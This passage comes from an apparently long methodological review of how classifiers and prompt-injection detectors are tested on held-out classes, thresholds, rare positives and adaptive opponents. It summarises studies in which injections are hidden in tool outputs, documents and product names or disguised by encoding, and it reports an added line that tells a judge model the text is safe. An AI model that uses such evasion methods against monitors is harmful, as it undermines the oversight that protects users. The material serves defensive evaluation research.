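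The failure of the second one is the most informative. Removing its chosen directions lost 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the loss came from those particular directions. The effect varied widely, from a gain of 21 points on the contest emails to a loss of 34 on the tool-call injections. The deleted directions also held 9.2% of the detector's weight vector, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Some of the features that show where a prompt came from also show whether it is malicious, so a method can't just delete them. Fomin describes this as consistent with an overlap but not as proof that one causes the other.

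The paper lists several limitations. The detectors need access to a model's internal features, which companies with closed models don't provide. The datasets are fixed, so the study doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the detector. The result also depends on which datasets are included. If several were built in the same way, holding one out will make the detector look better than it would be in use. If the datasets are unlike real traffic, the result could be too high or too low.

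The 0.912 compares scores from 17 different classifiers, one for each held-out dataset, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as a 0.3 from another. This mismatch may explain part of the fall in AUROC, but it can't explain the falls in accuracy on individual datasets. Some held-out prompts were also still in the training data, since Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. Removing the copies would probably widen the gap.

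### Designs that separate class from source

To find out whether a new class or a new source caused a poor result, a tester needs to vary them separately, which takes four tests. The miss rates in this table are invented.

| | Source in training | Source not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Class in training | Ordinary cross-validation: 5% | Hold out one source: 20% |
| Class not in training | Hold out one class from every source: 30% | Hold out the class and the source: 60% |

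Here a new source alone adds 15 points to the miss rate and a new class alone adds 25. Together they add 55, more than the sum of the two, so the tester couldn't have calculated the 60% miss rate from the other three rates. If every class has its own source, the tester can fill in only the top left and bottom right cells, and would report the rise from 5% to 60% as the effect of a new class.

The easiest improvement is to use several sources for each class. The tester can then hold out one source, and afterwards all of them, as Fomin did with harmful requests. But the sources have to be independent. Fomin's two datasets of extraction attacks share the same password instruction, so they count as one source, and we can't tell how much of the detector's 20% miss rate on them is due to the type of attack.

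It is better still if every source contains every class, including harmless examples. Few public datasets meet this standard, but researchers can build one that does. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) generated 5,441 prompts, most of which combine a task, such as summarising, with a short document. An extra instruction appears either inside the document or after it. In many datasets, an instruction inside a document is nearly always an attack. Akhi put both malicious and harmless instructions in each position, and a rule based on position alone was right only 54.4% of the time.

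Akhi then held out three types of attack from training. The detector's accuracy was 100% on a random test split but 75.5% on the held-out test, where calling everything malicious would score 66.0%. It caught 88.1% of attacks that split an instruction into pieces but only 18.2% of attacks in disguised text, such as reversed words or a computer encoding. All the prompts came from the same generator, so a change of source can't explain the drop in accuracy.

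*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) crossed two other factors, wording and placement. Harmful-sounding and innocent-sounding instructions each appeared both alone and inside the same set of documents. Three published detectors responded mainly to the harmful wording. Placing an instruction inside a document, which makes it an indirect injection, lowered their scores or did not raise them.

The same idea can help with a dataset that has too little variety. In one well-known set of jailbreaks, the prompts share one harmful request and differ mainly in the final string of characters, which is meant to defeat the model's safeguards, so a detector could do well by recognising the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore combines that style of attack with 850 different requests, and also tests the same requests without the added string.

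Liu separated the text of an attack from the form in which it arrives. PIGuard, a published detector, had been trained on 53 of a set of 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. Liu planted all 62 in the product names that a simulated shop's database returns to an AI agent. At a false alarm rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the database outputs containing an attack it had been trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on the text gave no visible advantage when the form was new, though nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison.

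A detector's score can depend heavily on whether it trained on inputs of the same form as those in the test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark called BIPIA, the best score of 15 detectors. It had trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, but none of the test attacks were among them, so the test was fair by the usual standard. On AgentDojo, where the attacks sit inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 2.1% and the best detector caught 82.2%. Liu searched the relevant parts of the best detector's training data and found none of AgentDojo's attack templates, but that detector had trained on inputs of the same general form.

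### Matched harmless data

A detector can also score well on a held-out attack because the harmless examples in the test look nothing like it. To avoid this, the harmless inputs should match the attacks in everything except the harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made such inputs by having a language model replace the harmful part of each request while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

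Their detectors, which like Fomin's use a language model's features, were right on 98.6% to 100% of the original harmful requests. On the matched harmless versions they were right on only 8% to 37%, and classified the rest as malicious. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions so they no longer followed the pattern of the harmful requests, accuracy went back up to between 83% and 100%. The detectors had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased. On the ordinary test, a much simpler program that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the detectors.

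These matched prompts are deliberately hard and sometimes odd, so the figures aren't an estimate of how many false alarms real users would see. But they show that the high scores on the ordinary test are no evidence that the detectors can recognise harm. The information needed for that was available, since the same language models were right at least 96.5% of the time when the researchers asked them whether a request was safe.

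Liu obtained matched data without rewriting anything. AgentDojo includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, and Liu ran each sequence twice, once normally and once with an attack planted in the data. Outputs that changed between runs contain the attack, and the rest are harmless. Both kinds come from the same tools and tasks, so a detector can't separate them by source.

Akhi's disguised attacks show that a test without matched data can be misleading. Adding 24 examples of the disguised and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%, so a leak of 24 examples into a training set of more than 4,000 would have been enough to invalidate the held-out test. Akhi then tested prompts with new disguises, half hiding an attack and half hiding a harmless instruction. With the 24 examples, the detector caught 96.0% of the attacks, up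 from 23.3%, but the share of harmless prompts it classified correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. It had learned to treat disguised text as an attack because no harmless prompt in its training data was disguised.

ProtectAI v2, a published detector, caught all 300 disguised attacks in Akhi's main test. On the new prompts, it caught 98% of the disguised attacks but correctly classified only 12% of the disguised harmless ones.

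## How far does the score predict performance in use?

Even when the held-out class is truly new and nothing else differs, the score is for a classifier trained without one of the available classes. The version released for use will normally be trained on all of them.

Leaving out a class tends to make the test pessimistic for an attack detector. Suppose a company holds out paper printouts and finds a 75% miss rate. It will put the printouts back into the training data before it sells the scanner, so the 75% is an estimate for some other attack that the company has no examples of, not for printouts. Even for that attack, the estimate is probably a little too high, because the released detector has one more type to learn from. The difference should matter more with seven known types than with 94.

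For a classifier that rejects unknown classes, it is less clear whether the score overestimates or underestimates performance in use. The released version is trained on one more class than each tested version, which makes mistakes more likely because a new input could resemble that class. But learning to recognise the extra class may also give the network features that help it separate new classes from known ones.

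Settings tuned on left-out classes can be less stable than evaluation scores. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tuned one constant of a rejection score on CIFAR-100, using Mondal and colleagues' method of tuning on left-out classes. The chosen value varied about tenfold between class splits, and the tuned rejection score did worse than one with nothing to tune. Testers should therefore be wary of copying a setting from one fold to the released model.

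Testing the released classifier itself, with one of its own classes treated as "new", avoids the mismatch but can give a misleading score. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a detector that measured how far a document lay from the training documents had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, well below chance. The training documents included memos, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911.

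### Classes unlike any in the list

Future classes may differ more from the known ones than any class the tester could hold out. In that case, the score would overstate how well an attack detector performs in use, since an attack that shares nothing with the known ones is harder to recognise.

Unknown classes are usually easier for a classifier to reject when they differ more from its training classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected 5% of images from known classes. Using the maximum softmax probability, it failed to reject 53% of images from CIFAR-100, which are also small photographs, but only 24% of handwritten digits. A tester might therefore hope that held-out classes from the same dataset are the hardest the classifier will face.

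Kirchheim and colleagues conclude that tests on held-out classes give no lower bound on performance. They trained the softmax baseline on some of the CIFAR-100 classes, with 1,000 random seeds, and tested it on the held-out classes, on photographs of house numbers and on two kinds of random noise. The house numbers were easier to reject than the held-out classes, but the noise tended to be harder, which is consistent with the noise result from Vaze and colleagues described earlier.

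Ordinary training doesn't determine how a network responds to noise, so the network may well classify it confidently. Few users will submit pure noise on purpose, but a broken sensor or a corrupted file can produce something similar. Krumpl and colleagues included synthetic images meant to imitate such faults in their ResNet-50 comparison. Results varied more between methods and networks on these images, and on images of digits and clothing, than on images close to the known classes. Noise and blank frames take almost no effort to generate, so it makes sense to add them to the test and report the results on them separately.

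### Unusual is not the same as new

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that many rejection errors occur because the methods measure the wrong thing. The tester wants to know whether an input belongs to none of the known classes. A feature distance measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a softmax probability measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to give. An input from a new class can have ordinary features and still be given a known label with high confidence.

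In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and rejecting inputs by feature distance gave an AUROC of 0.537.

The researchers estimated how much error would remain with any rejection score by training an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of images from both known and new classes. If the oracle can't separate the two using the network's features, the features probably lack the information. On a difficult set of new classes for ImageNet, the oracle's AUROC was still below 0.95 with the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data. This limit strictly applies only to linear boundaries, but it is generous because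 a real rejection score has no labelled examples of the new classes.

Other errors occur because the features contain the information needed to detect a new class, but the score doesn't isolate it. In one experiment, restricting a feature distance to the directions that worked best for a particular set of new images raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set made the score worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing the new class in advance.

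A classifier can have low confidence on known images and high confidence on new ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. Confidence separated these known images from new ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier was also as confident about new pictures of striped textures as about known images. Across 14 networks and several confidence scores, a threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

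The paper also covers the usual remedies:

- Training the network to be unsure about a collection of outside images improved rejection on most tests, but not on digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of the known classes.
- An "other" label trained on cups and skyscrapers worked for bottles and cans. It failed for hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known classes (keyboards and porcupines).
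- Averaging over many plausible versions of a classifier captures uncertainty due to limited data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, and rejection got worse, although new classes are no less likely to turn up.
- Larger networks with more pretraining did better, but the improvement on hard cases was slow.

Balachandran's results partly support the argument. Across 19 settings without the memo mistake, a classifier that had labels for the new class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The memo case also shows that an apparent failure to reject a new class can result from a fault in the test.

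Other work suggests that a classifier's scores contain more usable information than the top score alone. *Mining the Shadows* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a new input resembles one known class but lacks the features that real members share with related classes. A new animal might score high for "dog" but oddly low for "wolf". Liang and colleagues use the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others. With CLIP and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, this lowered the share of new images accepted only from 79% to 75%.

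The argument is a convincing reason not to expect any such score to work on every new class. Rejection can still be useful, because the features often do separate a new class from the known ones. But a high score with deer left out may only mean that the network happened to learn features that distinguish deer, which is little reason to expect the same for the next animal.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should discard wrong answers, whether or not the input is new. If a classifier trained on dogs would label a blurred dog "frog", rejecting the picture counts as a false alarm in an open-set test but prevents a mistake in use. By that standard, the test understates how useful the monitor is.

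### AUROC and the threshold

AUROC can also hide large differences at the threshold a system will actually use. These are averages from Liang and colleagues for the CIFAR-10 network on six sets of outside images:

| Rejection score | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.898 | 37% |
| Maximum logit | 0.899 | 48% |
| Feature distance | 0.879 | 38% |

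The first two scores have almost the same AUROC, but the maximum logit's miss rate on new images is 11 percentage points higher than the other's. The feature distance has the lowest AUROC but misses far fewer new images than the maximum logit.

Even these miss rates apply only at a threshold that produces exactly 5% false alarms. In use, the operator sets the threshold in advance, and the inputs may change afterwards. Biswas measured the effect on prompt-injection detectors. For each one, he chose the threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts in a standard dataset, then kept it fixed while changing the test data. The fourth detector in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model asked to judge whether a text contains an attack. The document attacks are instructions hidden in emails and tables that tell the model to do something that sounds harmless, such as translate its answer.

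| Detector | Missed, standard dataset | Missed, jailbreaks | Missed, documents | False alarms, documents | AUROC, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 69.3% | 39.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 53.2% | 1.0% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 83.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% | 0.585 |
| Language model as judge | 31.2% | 8.1% | 80.5% | 0.1% | 0.909 |

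Thresholds intended to give a 1% false alarm rate gave rates from 0.1% to 39.7% on documents. ProtectAI v2 and the judge both missed most of the document attacks. ProtectAI v2 tended to score harmless documents above the attacks, so moving its threshold would help little. The judge generally scored attacks above harmless documents, but its scores for documents were lower overall, so its threshold was too high for them. An operator could correct this using only harmless documents, by lowering the threshold until the judge flags 1% of them.

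Biswas ran the document attacks, including some with openly harmful content, against two language models, and about two in five worked. The two larger dedicated detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks, and the smallest had missed at least 97%.

Biswas also stresses that the detectors were nearly certain that the attacks they missed were harmless. This is less informative than it sounds, because the three dedicated detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, so any attack they missed must have scored below 0.028.

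Fitting more than a threshold can make the reported score even less reliable. Some methods fit a whole rejection score to outside images, then test it on other images from the same outside dataset. Lee and Kang got an AUROC of 0.945 this way, using the features of CIFAR-100 networks. When they fitted the rejection score to other outside datasets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a score that needs no fitting. Choosing a single constant on the benchmark's tuning images caused no such loss.

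The ranking of methods can change too. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied detectors that look for signs of an attack in the record of an AI agent's actions, such as sending email or making payments. Some detectors rely on which software tools the agent called. When the detectors had seen fewer than about half of the tools in training, their ranking reversed. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely prevented this. A buyer who picked the best detector from a test with familiar tools could end up with one of the worst for an agent that uses unfamiliar tools.

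### When new classes are rare

Precision depends on how common new classes are. If s is the share of inputs that are new, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate,

precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

The ten-class example had one new input in ten, 62% recall and 5% false alarms. With rarer new inputs, the same classifier would do much worse:

| Share of inputs that are new | Share of rejections that are right |
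|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

If 1% of inputs belong to new classes, 10,000 inputs include 100 new ones. The classifier rejects 62 of these, but it also rejects 495 (5%) of the 9,900 known ones, so someone checking the rejections has to look at 557 inputs to find 62 new ones. For half of the rejections to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6% without reducing recall, but a stricter threshold normally reduces recall.

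Whether 11% is acceptable depends on how much harm false alarms and missed cases do. Looking through 557 medical scans to find 62 unfamiliar conditions might be worthwhile, but a chatbot that refuses eight harmless requests for every new kind of attack it stops would annoy its users.

Tests usually contain a far larger share of positives than real use does, so the precision they measure is too optimistic. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiment, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on what share of the harmless sessions looked suspicious.

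*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose measured precision averaged 95.5% on two collections where at least 82% of items were positive. Its precision was 18.3% on a third collection, where 10.5% of items were positive. The formula predicted 17.7% for that collection, given the detector's recall on it.

AUROC does not show the drop in precision when positives become rarer, because it compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which precision falls from 94.4% to 47.2% when positives go from 50% of the data to 5%, although the ROC curve stays the same.

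The effect can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated images. In its tests, a combination of several detectors had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of a single one. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

Nobody knows in advance how common new classes will be, so a tester can report precision for several plausible shares, as in the table above. This requires a good estimate of the false alarm rate, which takes many inputs from known classes. A test of 300 harmless inputs with no false alarms is consistent with a false alarm rate of 1%, which is high enough for false alarms to far outnumber correct detections of a rare attack.

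### Opponents who adapt

A held-out attack doesn't adapt to the detector. Whoever collected the paper printouts of eyes was not trying to beat this particular detector, whereas a real opponent can notice that an attempt failed, change it and try again, and may need to succeed only once.

If a detector catches each attempt independently with 95% probability, the chance that at least one of 45 attempts succeeds is 90%. Real attempts are not independent, and a system can block an account after a few failures, but an opponent who learns from each failure can do better than one who guesses. The score on a fixed held-out class therefore probably overstates how well the detector will do against a determined opponent.

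To measure how well a detector withstands an opponent trying to evade it, a person or program has to play the opponent. The tester first decides what counts as success, what the opponent knows about the detector and how many attempts it gets, then reports how often the opponent succeeds. A successful attempt must still do what the opponent wants, because getting a harmless message past a filter is easy. If the developers then train the detector on the successful attempts, the tester needs to start a new search against the new version, which may still miss attempts it wasn't trained on.

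In a modest test of this kind, Biswas used a program with no access to the detectors' internals to rewrite prompt injections as innocent-looking prose. The detectors' miss rate rose close to 100%, and some of the rewritten attacks still worked when Biswas tried them on live models.

In another test, Biswas added a short instruction to about 210 attacks, telling the judge that the text was safe. The judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%, but the miss rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 fell from 56% to 4%, and that of ProtectAI v2 fell from 68% to 19%. A trick aimed at one detector can make an attack easier for another to catch, which is a reason to combine different kinds of detector. An opponent who knows about both detectors could still look for an attack that evades both.

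Few evaluations test a classifier against opponents who adapt. Only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed did so, and their own experiments assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. If a weak opponent evades the classifier in such a test, a stronger one should do at least as well, but if the opponent fails, the test shows only that this opponent didn't evade the classifier in the attempts it had.
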